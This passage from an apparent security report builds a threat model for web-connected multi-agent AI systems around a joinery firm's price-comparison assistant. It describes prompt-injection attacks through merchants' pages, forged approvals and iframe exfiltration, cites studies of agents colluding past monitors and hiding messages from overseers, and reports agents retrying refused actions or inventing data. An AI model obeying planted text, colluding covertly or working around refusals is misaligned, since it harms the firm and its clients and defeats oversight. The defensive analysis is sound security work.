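The fixed list hardly helped, because the planted actions were not on it. A shared policy must allow everything any agent needs, so the agent that read the poisoned test results could also edit the code. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 runs, but the software allowed it in only three.

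All three successful attacks came from an instruction file that the agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can get through if a grant is wider than the subtask needs, or if planted text influences which rights the orchestrator proposes. A compromised orchestrator can therefore still give the wrong agent rights, up to the ceiling. An allowed command can also run hostile code from the project, so CapScope needs a sandbox around it.

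CapScope more than doubled the average time, partly because agents kept retrying calls the software had refused. In two of its seven failed repairs, the ceiling left out a permission the job needed. The test covered five small Python bugs and one model, Qwen3.5-Flash. The permissions needed for larger jobs are harder to predict from a request and a list of file names, so those jobs would probably run into missing permissions more often.

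For the price comparison, the files agent could open only three contracts instead of the whole drive, and the mail agent could write to only one recipient. Google's business version of Chrome sets a looser limit. According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an agent there can open only data that the employee it works for can open. That would keep an apprentice's agent out of the payroll, but the owner's agent could still read everything.

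### Credentials that expire

If each agent has its own login for each job, the firm's mail server and shared drive can apply separate limits and record which agent did what. Giving each login an expiry time also limits how long a thief can use it. Cline's exposed publishing token still worked eight days after the company thought it had deleted the token, whereas a token with a one-hour limit would have expired by then.

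An agent can also use a login without seeing the password. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the model has no direct access to stored passwords and that the browser's password manager signs in after the user confirms. Planted text can't make a model reveal a password it never received. But the merchant's attack would take only minutes and use a valid login throughout, so expiry would not affect it.

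### Limits on destinations

Egress control restricts the traffic that leaves a system. Its simplest form is an allow-list, where a gateway or browser blocks requests to any address not on the list. This stops an agent from contacting a server that an attacker has just set up, whatever the model has read.

However, the list doesn't restrict what an approved site sends back, which can include strangers' comments and advertisements. In the joinery firm's case, the adversary owns an approved site, because the web agent has to visit the merchants' sites to compare prices. Checking exact addresses has the same limit, and OpenAI warns that a page that passes its check may still contain misleading or harmful instructions.

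In Chrome's design, a component that never sees web content decides for each task which sites the agent may read and which of those it may also click and type on. Data from any site the agent reads can go only to sites where it may also click and type. The browser hides embedded frames from unrelated sites, including most advertisements. If the model writes a web address itself, a fixed check allows it only if it is a known public address. The joinery firm's web agent could read three merchants' pages but not type on them. Parker says Google started with a simpler version that keeps a single list of sites where the agent may both read and act, and expected to adjust it to reduce friction.

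In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how an attacker can use an embedded frame to steal data from a site where the user is logged in. The attacker's page embeds a frame from that site, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page. Text planted in the page tells the agent to include the frame's contents in the summary and type it into a form, which then submits itself to the attacker. Early in 2026 they tested seven AI browsers and carried out this attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for it, provided that an injection succeeded. The attack works only if the sensitive site lets other pages embed it.

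Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security in these tests but limited their agents more. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode makes a similar trade-off. It reliably protects against many leaks, but it turns off or limits live browsing, images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads, which removes much of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

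### A browser without the user's logins

Brave creates a new profile when a user turns on AI browsing. This profile does not receive cookies, logins or stored site data from the ordinary one, so a hijacked agent has no open email or bank account to use. Atlas has a "logged out mode" that lets the agent work without the user's passwords (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's security chief, quoted by Willison, recommends this mode unless the task requires an account, and considers logged-in mode most appropriate for narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

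The agent then can't do anything that requires an account. Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude in Chrome, which uses people's existing logins because it is meant for internal dashboards and supplier portals. The joinery firm could give its web agent a profile that holds only the firm's three merchant accounts. The agent would see trade prices but have no access to the firm's email. If those accounts can place orders, though, the agent may be able to order timber.

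### What a signature proves

An agent's software signs a message by computing a code from the text and a secret key. The recipient's software checks the code, which no longer matches if anyone has changed the text. A program without the key cannot pose as the web agent. But if the merchant's page fools the web agent, the agent's software will sign a table that includes the merchant's note, and the signature will be valid. Payment systems have a similar problem. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that software must check a model's proposed transactions against the operator's policy each time, even with cryptographic proof of consent.

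Provenance tracking records where content came from, much as CaMeL's interpreter does for values within a program. The mail agent's software could then detect that an address came from a web page, but this helps only if a rule blocks the use of that address.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested signing alongside three other defences. Their system had six agents that analysed financial documents, and they attacked it in 14 ways with 50 texts each. The starting point was a system whose only protection was instructions in its prompts. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column, calculated from the others, gives each of the 14 attacks equal weight:

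| Defence | User's input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Signing and provenance | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
| Checking text as it enters and leaves each agent | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Tools limited by role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Watching for unusual message patterns | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
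| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Of the four defences, text checks were the most effective when used alone. Limiting tools was the least effective by this measure because an agent can do harm with the tools it is supposed to have, although it did stop every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Together, the four defences added about 5% to the running time, and the text checker wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages.

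Paul and Nandy report that attack success fell overall from 31.2% to 4.2%, but their category figures average 3.2%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Their 2.8% result for signing is also hard to explain. They say signing prevents three of the four attacks on messages, but the fourth, which floods an agent with text until its instructions drop out of view, succeeded 28% of the time. Even if signing had stopped the other three completely, the average would be 7%. One of those three also comes from a compromised agent, whose messages would normally carry valid signatures.

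The starting rates are probably too high for current systems, because Paul and Nandy tested models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and report the highest rate among the three for each attack. The 4.2% figure, however, may be too low, because they revised failed attacks to get past the prompts but not the new defences.

### When the reviewing agent is wrong

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether an attack got past the agent that reviews requests from whether a harmful action followed. Most tests merge these two questions. Their pipeline has a Supervisor that passes tasks along, a Researcher that retrieves documents, a Validator that approves or rejects the action, and an Executor that changes a database of email records. The Executor can require a signed token, valid once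 and for one task, and permission from a "policy oracle", which is ordinary code that looks up whether the action is allowed on that data and never reads the retrieved documents.

They measure the review with a Judgment Bypass Rate:

JBR = *N*_b / *N*_a

Here *N*_a is the number of attacked trials with an unsafe action, and *N*_b is the number of those trials in which the attack bypassed or misled the Validator's review. A separate measure is the share of unsafe actions that the Executor carried out.

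The first attack simulated poisoned shared memory by replacing the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. The Executor carried out every unsafe action without the two checks and none with them. The JBR was still 100% with the checks, by design, because no real review took place. But the trial does show that a pipeline can block unsafe actions even when its reviewer has failed completely.

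Safin and colleagues then gave the attacker the signing key and removed the checks one at a time. The policy oracle alone stopped every attack, while the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign anything. This comparison used a single run of 60 tasks, but the logic doesn't depend on the sample. Tokens should prevent forgery and reuse by an attacker without the key, though the team did not test this.

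The second attack put a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. It never caused an unsafe action, even with both checks off, because the Validator flagged the forged approval as suspicious. But the Validator also blocked 53 of 108 legitimate tasks (49.1%) with the checks on. The checks apply only after the Validator has approved something, so they could not reduce these false alarms.

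An additional model call, the Observer, read the Researcher's summary before the Validator did and deleted any claim that someone had already approved the task. This reduced false alarms to 7.4%, or eight of 108. The JBR rose from zero to 4.2%, perhaps because the Validator no longer saw the obvious warning sign, but the policy oracle stopped the unsafe actions that the Validator let through. The forged approvals were blatant, so the Observer may do much worse against subtle ones.

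The main tests used a policy copied from the answer key, so the perfect results were unsurprising. A second policy, which the researchers wrote by hand without the answers, also let no unsafe action through. In practice, someone has to write such a policy for every kind of action, and the Executor will carry out any harmful action the policy allows.

### Why people approve too readily

Human approval seems to avoid the need for a complete policy, because a person can judge each case. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

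People who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It correctly referred all seven, and people then approved 46%. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, and approved 67% when prompted.

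Some of those approvals may have been real preferences. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but not very alarming. Yan also assigned some of the third group after random assignment had ended. Still, these people only had to supervise for a few minutes and had nothing else to attend to. All three groups felt highly in control.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, actions ran without any prompt, often because the user had switched off prompts rather than answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, means approving whatever that script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval among software practitioners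 may reflect fatigue or a deadline more than growing trust. When one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach.

A careful person can also misjudge an action, because the information needed to judge it may not be in the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point. If the mail agent asks to send a contract to a merchant's sales office, the owner sees a familiar company and an ordinary attachment. The approval prompt doesn't show that the address came from a web page an hour earlier, or that the contract belongs to a competitor. The same paper cites work by Wang showing that the action an agent carries out can differ from the one the user approved.

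### Fewer prompts, and a second model

Browser makers have responded by asking users for approval less often. Brave asks only when a second model flags an action as inconsistent with the user's request, rather than for each site. Chrome asks before the agent visits banking or medical sites or signs in with a stored password, and tries to pause before it makes purchases or sends messages. Chrome also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to vet every proposed action.

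Neither of these second models reads web pages directly. Parker says this ensures that a page can't poison the critic directly. Brave points out that a hostile page can still influence the second model indirectly by shaping the first model's output, which the second model reads.

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing approval. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) announced that Claude can act without asking about each step, while a classifier compares its actions with the user's request. Attacks by professional testers succeeded 3.8% of the time against Opus 5 without additional safeguards. With the classifier and with probes that scan incoming text, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. The safeguards of November 2025 had lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

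In every mode, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files, and companies can restrict it to approved sites. Automatic approval uses more of a customer's allowance. Anthropic suggests manual approval for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

The joinery firm could let software send the summary to the bookkeeper without asking the owner, and require approval only for recipients the owner hadn't named. The approval request would show the full address, the page it came from and every attachment. The software would then send exactly the message the owner approved, so that no agent could change it afterwards.

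## Writing the threat model, with a worked example

Few small firms will adopt every available control, and some controls would stop the joinery firm's assistant from doing its job. A written threat model shows which controls the firm needs. The example here covers the oak price comparison and two changes the owner wants to make: adding the shared notes file and letting the mail agent exchange messages with a merchant's new sales agent.

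The team lists assets and parties, draws the data flows, marks who can write to each input and lists the adversaries. It then traces the paths to harm, ranks them, assigns controls and chooses tests.

### Assets and parties

Describing each asset as a loss helps the owner rank it. The owner can picture "a merchant finds out what we pay its rivals" and estimate what it would cost, which is harder to do with "confidentiality of contracts". The firm could also buy oak based on a false price, leak payroll or client records, or send a client a fraudulent email from its own account.

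*ToolMinimize* (2026) treats the company behind each tool as a separate party with its own data policies. It notes that a single request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls, and that users have agreed only to the practices of the agent they talk to, not to those of the agents it delegates to. The joinery firm's list of parties therefore includes the companies that supply its model, search tool and mail tool, as well as its staff. It also includes merchants and clients, whose data the firm holds.

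### Who can write to each input

The team can draw most of the data-flow diagram from the nine steps of the price comparison and check it against the reference design in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents. That design has a planner, tools, memory and messages between agents. *Silent Egress* (2026) adds an easily missed trust boundary inside each agent, at the software that joins the user's instructions and outside content into one text for the model.

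| Input | Who can write to it directly | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Any member of staff | Orchestrator |
| Merchants' price pages | The merchant, and anyone whose content the page loads | Web agent |
| Search results | The search company, and anyone whose page it lists | Web agent |
| Contracts on the drive | Staff, and merchants that drafted a contract | Files agent |
| Replies from the sales agent | The merchant, and whoever can influence its agent | Mail agent |
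| Notes file, as proposed | Staff and every agent | Every agent |
| Tool descriptions and results | The tool's supplier | The agent that uses the tool |

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes how a real web page loads content from several parties, such as a payment form from another site. The paper assumes that the site's owner is honest and that the attacker controls only part of the page. The joinery firm can't assume this, because its main suspect is the merchant who owns the page.

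The table gives only direct writers. To find the indirect ones, let *D*(*v*) be the direct writers at point *v* in the diagram, and let *W*(*v*) be everyone who can influence what is there:

*W*(*v*) = *D*(*v*) ∪ ⋃ *W*(*u*), over every *u* with an arrow to *v*

The team starts with the direct writers and follows the arrows until no set grows. For the orchestrator's message to the mail agent, the set includes the person asking, all three merchants, whoever wrote the other pages the web agent read, and every tool supplier. If software at some arrow lets only a number through, the writers stay in the set, but the team notes that they can supply only a number.

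### Five kinds of adversary

The first adversary is anyone who controls a web page the agents visit, here a merchant that wants its rivals' prices and can rewrite its page after every visit. The second is an outside agent, here the merchant's sales agent, which bargains for its owner and may also pass on text from another customer. The third is a tool supplier, which can change what the mail tool does in an update. The fourth is a user, such as an apprentice who is curious about everyone's pay. The fifth is the firm's own agents, which may go beyond their task without prompting from an outsider.

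The *Worked Example* for MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's threat modelling method for agents, has a similar list of adversaries. It models three agents that review, prepare and release software. The adversaries include a compromised agent and faulty model output, which has no motive.

The team should also record what each adversary can see. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies attackers who control some of the agents in a system, and varies whether they know the honest agents' answers, the rule for combining answers and the model behind the manager agent. The merchant probably knows none of these, but it can see its own server log and any email that reaches it, which is enough to learn which wording worked.

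### Eight paths to harm

The team follows the arrows forward from each adversary's inputs and applies the path test. It also works backward from each loss with an attack tree, which breaks an adversary's goal into sub-goals joined by AND or OR (*ThreatForest*, 2026). A merchant could obtain a rival's contract price by email OR through a web request. The email route requires the orchestrator to accept the merchant's pretext AND the files agent to open the contract AND the mail agent to send it. Blocking any one step closes the email route, but the firm has to close the web route separately.

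The scores below run from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They are illustrative judgments about the system before it has any controls.

| Path | Starts with | Passes through | Harm | Likelihood | Damage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract theft | Merchant's page | Web agent, orchestrator, files agent, mail agent | A merchant receives its rivals' contracts | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| False price | Merchant's page | Web agent, orchestrator, mail agent | The firm chooses the wrong supplier | 3 | 2 | 6 |
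| Poisoned notes | Merchant's page | Web agent, notes file, mail agent in a later job | Renewal terms go to a planted address | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Leak in negotiation | Merchant's sales agent | Mail agent, orchestrator, files agent, mail agent | The merchant learns what its rivals charge | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Payroll request | Apprentice | Orchestrator, files agent | The apprentice learns everyone's pay | 2 | 2 | 4 |
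| Leak by web request | Merchant's page | Web agent, orchestrator, files agent, web agent | Contract prices appear in the merchant's server log | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Dishonest mail tool | Tool supplier | Mail tool | A stranger gets a copy of every email | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Borrowed password | The firm's agents | Web agent, orchestrator, files agent, web agent | An agent logs in with a client's password | 1 | 2 | 2 |

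Contract theft comes first because the merchant can keep trying and the firm can't take the contracts back. The false price is just as likely, since a merchant can lie on its own page without any AI trick, but the firm would probably notice it when the invoice arrived.

The products are a starting point for discussion. Microsoft once paired STRIDE with a rating scheme called DREAD, which fell out of use because its scores were too subjective, according to *TRACE* (2026). Multiplying two scores can also understate a rare but disastrous threat. The dishonest mail tool scores only 3 here, yet it would expose every email the firm sends. The owner might deal with it early anyway, because locking the tool to one version takes a few minutes.

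### Estimating exposure to hostile pages

Suppose the owner also wants a survey of the whole oak market, and ten web agents read 40 pages each. Assume that 0.1% of pages are hostile and that 2% of hostile pages succeed in taking over the agent that reads them. If the pages are independent, the chance that at least one agent is compromised is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.02)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.8%

or about eight surveys per thousand. One agent that reads 40 pages has a risk of about 0.08%. In this calculation the risk comes from the number of pages, so a single agent that read all 400 would also have a risk of 0.8%.

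Both assumptions are illustrative. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 100,000, and the models they tested followed 1.6% of them. With those figures, about one survey in 16,000 would go wrong, usually harmlessly.

Independence is the weaker assumption, because all ten agents run the same model. A 2% success rate could mean that every attack works one time in fifty, or that one attack in fifty works every time and the rest never work. Suppose the second is true and all the hostile pages use the same wording. About 33% of surveys would include at least one hostile page, so the average risk per survey would be 2% of 33%, or 0.66%. This is slightly lower than before, but the compromises would be clustered. Over 1,000 surveys, the firm would have a 98% chance of no compromises and a 2% chance of about 330. The owner could therefore infer little about next year's risk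 from a year without compromises.

Attackers can also raise their success rate by testing attacks on a copy of the system. Wang and colleagues built a copy of a multi-agent system, tried malicious answers on it, had a model diagnose each failure, and revised the answers. Their success rate against existing ways of combining agents' answers reached 100% in some settings. If attackers on the web could raise their success rate from 2% to 80%, the risk would be 27% for the ten-agent survey and 3% for the single agent. An 80% rate is near the top of the range that Dziemian and colleagues found when they replayed successful attacks on other models.

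Averages for the whole web don't apply to the price comparison, where one hostile merchant would make up a third of the web agent's sources.

Running several different models is one possible remedy. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warns that agents built on one model tend to share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting each other. Different models should help when an attack has to fool several agents, such as two that must agree on a price. But if compromising one agent is enough, adding a weaker model gives the attacker an easier target.

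Majority rules have a similar limit. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that picks the answer most similar to a large enough group of the others, and it stopped every attack they tried. The rule assumes that most of the agents are honest, so if ten copies of one model all repeat a false answer from the same web page, it will pick that answer.

### Controls and tests

Each path should have at least one control that works even when every model does what the attacker wants.

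| Path | Control | What it leaves open | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract theft | The mail server accepts only recipients whom the owner named or approved | Odd text in the bookkeeper's email | Plant a request for contracts on a copy of the page and check the mail log |
| False price | Software flags any price more than 10% away from the last invoice | Smaller lies | Change one price on the copy |
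| Poisoned notes | Only staff can edit the notes | False facts that staff copy in | Plant a new address, run another job the next day and check the mail log |
| Leak in negotiation | Messages to and from the sales agent use a fixed form for grade, quantity, price and date | False prices and dates | Send a reply that asks what rivals charge |
| Payroll request | The drive applies the rights of the person asking | Anything that person may read | Ask for the payroll from an apprentice's account |
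| Leak by web request | The gateway blocks live fetches once an agent has opened a contract | Leaks of what the agents already knew | Request a new address after opening a contract |
| Dishonest mail tool | The firm fixes the tool's version, and the mail server checks recipients | Copies that the tool sends by another route | Install a test version that adds a blind copy |
| Borrowed password | The files agent can open only the contracts the job needs | Other unauthorised shortcuts | Put the copy behind a login and a dummy password on the drive |

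The mail server has to check the recipients, because a malicious tool could add a blind copy after an earlier check. In negotiation, the adversary is a recipient the owner has approved, so the firm needs the fixed form as well as the list of recipients.

The owner's plan to let every agent write to the notes would undermine the rule on web requests. One agent could save a contract price on Monday, and another could send it to a merchant on Tuesday before anyone had opened a contract. If only staff can edit the notes and they leave contract prices out, the firm avoids both this problem and the planted address. Staff then have to type in their own preferences, which seems a small burden for a firm of twelve.

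The written model should also include a status column for controls, because a reader could otherwise easily mistake a planned control for one that exists. The *Worked Example* gives a status for each of its 32 controls, only five of which are fully in place. It then rates the remaining risk and states whether the owner accepts that risk.

To test a control, the team can replace the orchestrator with a script that always obeys the planted text, then check whether the forbidden email or web request got through. A single failure shows a fault, and the wording of the attack hardly matters. To test a model's resistance to planted text, the team needs many attempts with varied wording, and it should run them on the whole system because an agent may behave differently on its own. In both cases, the team should check the server's logs instead of relying on the agents' reports.

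Some of this work may become easier to reuse. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes scripts that imitate prompt injection against a company chatbot and let the tester choose the model. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs ATLAS, plans to release the code.

### What the frameworks add

A team using STRIDE can easily find the payroll request, because it is a plain case of information disclosure. Contract theft is harder to find, because nobody has spoofed the sender or tampered with the message on the arrow from the web agent to the orchestrator, and the web agent is allowed to send it. *TRACE* criticises STRIDE's categories for leaving out who is acting and whether the action was authorised. It adds that STRIDE depends on a good diagram and produces long, unranked lists for complex systems. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) objects that STRIDE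 was made for predictable software and does not naturally cover attacks on a model's reasoning, but still uses STRIDE's six categories to sort threats. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for attacks specific to agents, which gives contract theft a label, but the team still has to trace the attack path.

MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model and its data up to the marketplace where agents interact with users and each other. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) lists threats for each layer and then looks for attacks that cross layers. This method would prompt the joinery firm to ask questions its eight paths omit, such as who could alter the logs or what a tampered model might do.

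Layers are less helpful for tracing the merchant's text, because all the messages between the firm's agents belong to the same layer. Huang's threat for hierarchical systems is an attacker who takes over a high-level agent and commands those below it, whereas the merchant starts at the bottom. The *Worked Example* does cover this case. A malicious code submission misleads the reviewing agent, and its false approval leads the release agent to publish the code with valid credentials.

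OWASP has published a list of risks and a guide, the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies its catalogue of agent threats to systems with several agents. The guide combines the catalogue with MAESTRO's layers and adds case studies. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies gaps that include unsafe delegation and covert coordination between agents. Unsafe delegation is central to contract theft, and OpenAI's agents demonstrated covert coordination in July 2026.

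OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026) is shorter and easier for a small firm to use. Its entry on rogue agents can cover the borrowed password, and a team can use its entry on misplaced human trust to consider whether the bookkeeper would doubt a confidently worded summary. Contract theft, however, fits at least three entries: goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse. *MCP-38* (2026) found that tools that turn malicious after approval also have no single place in the list. A team could therefore write something under every heading and still leave the attack path open.

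MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems, is most useful for judging likelihood. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of evidence for each technique: researchers have made it work, testers have used it on a realistic system, or criminals have used it in a real incident. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the catalogue now has monthly releases, and a continuing project with industry partners had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques by the April 2026 update. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A defender could start with controls against those. Because ATLAS covers adversaries, it helps less with problems that involve no outside attacker, such as a borrowed password.

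The frameworks above mostly help a team name and find threats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, also covers who can act. It distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. The joinery firm's four agents belong to the first group. Dealing with the merchant's sales agent puts the firm in the third, unless the two companies agree on rules. For open environments, the report suggests either restricting the agents tightly or dealing only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The infrastructure for such standards is not yet widely available, so the fixed form is the practical choice.

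The same report covers failures that have no attacker. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources recounts an experiment in which an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had been lost and tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. An invented discount could spread through the joinery firm's notes in the same way. But the report deliberately leaves out failures of single agents, so it offers little on how a web page takes over the first agent.

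In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure such gaps by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's agentic security work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Threats from unpredictable model behaviour had the weakest coverage, with an average score of 1.231 on a three-point scale. These scores are only a rough guide, because generative AI drafted the threats before an expert reviewed them. The paper's claim that no framework covers most of any single category is also hard to reconcile with OWASP's 65.3% overall.

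A firm this size could reasonably begin with its own diagram and paths, then use the Top 10 to look for omissions and ATLAS to check its likelihood scores. MAESTRO suits a company that runs its own infrastructure and has staff for each layer.

### When to redo it

A threat model describes a system at one point in time. The last of Huang's six steps is to keep watching for new threats and update the model as the system changes. In the *Agentic Security* slides, Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-leader of OWASP's Top 10, also warns against treating assurance as "one and done". A post from the Cloud Security Alliance describes a tool that builds threat modelling into software development and release.

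The joinery firm has no such process, but it can write four triggers at the top of its document:

- **A new tool.** If the orchestrator could place orders, a false price might bring a lorry of the wrong timber instead of a misleading summary.
- **A new site.** A fourth merchant adds one likely writer, while a woodworking forum adds everyone with an account. Either site could also receive data in a web request.
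- **A new model.** The diagram stays the same, but every likelihood that depended on the old model's behaviour needs fresh tests. The controls outside the model should still hold.
- **A new route between agents.** If the web agent could message the mail agent directly, any check on the orchestrator's calls would miss that message.

Some of these triggers are changes that suppliers can make without telling the firm, such as changing a tool's description or replacing the model behind a service. The firm should therefore record the versions it tested and compare them with the current ones on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter.

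## Are these systems a distinct class?

Web-connected multi-agent systems are a distinct class for threat modelling if a threat model written for a single agent, or for agents in a local sandbox, leaves out important attacks or relies on guarantees that no longer hold. If they only add more of the same attack paths, it makes sense for a firm to extend its existing threat model rather than start again. A higher attack success rate alone doesn't make them a distinct class, because it changes the scores in the threat model but not the list of paths.

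*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) uses a typical threat model for a simpler system, in which one agent serves one user and hostile text appears in emails, files and database records. It excludes attacks between agents, poisoned tool descriptions and attacks that persist in memory between sessions. If the joinery firm copied this scope, it would miss both the poisoned notes and the step where a merchant's text reaches the mail agent as an instruction from the orchestrator. But a lone agent with a notes file can also read a poisoned note, so only the relayed instruction depends on having several agents.

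### Two comparisons in one

Comparing a web-connected team with a sandboxed agent changes two things at once:

| | No web access | Web access |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | An agent that sorts files the owner chose | An agent with a browser, the firm's files and its email |
| Several agents | The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | The joinery firm's assistant |

A sandbox model assumes that strangers can neither write to the system nor receive data from it, so it leaves out outside parties such as merchants. By that standard, web-connected systems are clearly distinct from sandboxed ones, however many agents they have.

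Adding agents creates messages that one agent writes and another carries out. Whether this also creates a distinct class is more controversial.

### The case for a distinct class

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that multi-agent security should be a field of its own. Its central premise is that security is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. It cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who gave the difficult parts of a task to Claude 3 Opus and the parts it would refuse to a weaker, jailbroken Llama 2 model. Together the models produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either alone. The Llama model was "safe" only because it wasn't capable enough, but the proof by Peters-Gill and colleagues supports the same premise for control-flow integrity.

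Another reason given for treating these systems as distinct is that their agents communicate in free prose, while older distributed systems use messages with fixed formats and meanings. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that such agents fall outside the threat models of classical tools such as Byzantine fault tolerance, which keeps a system working when some of its computers send false messages. With unsigned messages, *n* computers can agree despite *f* faulty ones only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. This protection, like a majority vote, fails when one web page fools every copy of the same model.

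The paper also argues that an overseer who reads every message may still miss a conspiracy, because agents can hide messages in their choice of words. Language models have done this in experiments without being trained to. The paper calls its approach "anticipatory" because it covers threats that few people have yet seen in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left each other readable notes, so they didn't need hidden messages to communicate.

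Finally, the attacker may be a growing coalition of agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore want threat models to record where an attacker sits in the network of agents and how far its influence spreads. *ORBIT* (2026) found that, in one scenario, a language model acting as a monitor cut the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12% but did not change the 30% success rate of two colluding agents. In another scenario, collusion brought no measurable advantage.

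Paul and Nandy go further, claiming that a failure in which one unchecked tool output compromises a whole pipeline "cannot occur in single-model systems". They describe their 14 attacks as specific to multi-agent systems, but two of their four categories are hostile user input and hostile tool output, which a single agent also faces.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also plans to treat single-agent and multi-agent systems separately. NIST (2025) proposed a set of overlays for AI, each a selection of controls from its general security catalogue, SP 800-53, adapted to one type of system. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), lists the two as separate use cases. The project took that name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".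 At that point NIST had posted an outline of the overlay for predictive AI but none for agents. Outsiders can't yet tell which controls will differ, and the two agent overlays could turn out to be nearly identical.

### The case for continuity

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program. Software outside the model should check every action against a policy. This check protects against a prohibited action whether a web page, another agent or the model's own training caused it.

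The paper maps eleven real attacks on agents to five established security principles. All eleven involved a failure to control where information flowed, and at least six involved excessive privileges. Most of the attacks were on individual products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, so they are better evidence that web agents share the security problems of older software than that multi-agent systems share those of single agents.

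The Hugging Face incident involved many agents, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains it with the same principles, as a failure to check every request, control information flow and limit privileges. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* had described both weaknesses of the package service, an indirect route out and a hidden channel, in 1973. It said that any untrusted program called by a confined program must be confined too. It also showed that a program could leak data through things not designed for communication. One example was the locks that stop two programs from changing a file at once, while OpenAI's agents used folder names as their hidden channel.

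Non-composition isn't new either. In 1988 Daryl McCullough showed that two components can each meet a formal definition of security while the system formed by connecting them does not. The proof about agents is another case of this problem, but a builder who checks each agent separately still needs to know about it.

OpenAI writes that attacking agent collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain vital. But its report also calls the agents' abilities a "critical shift". Organisations can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that human attention limits how many routes an attacker can try. These statements are compatible if the security principles stay the same while attackers become more capable. Agents are now more likely to find and exploit a configuration mistake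 that a human intruder might have overlooked, so OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security goal.

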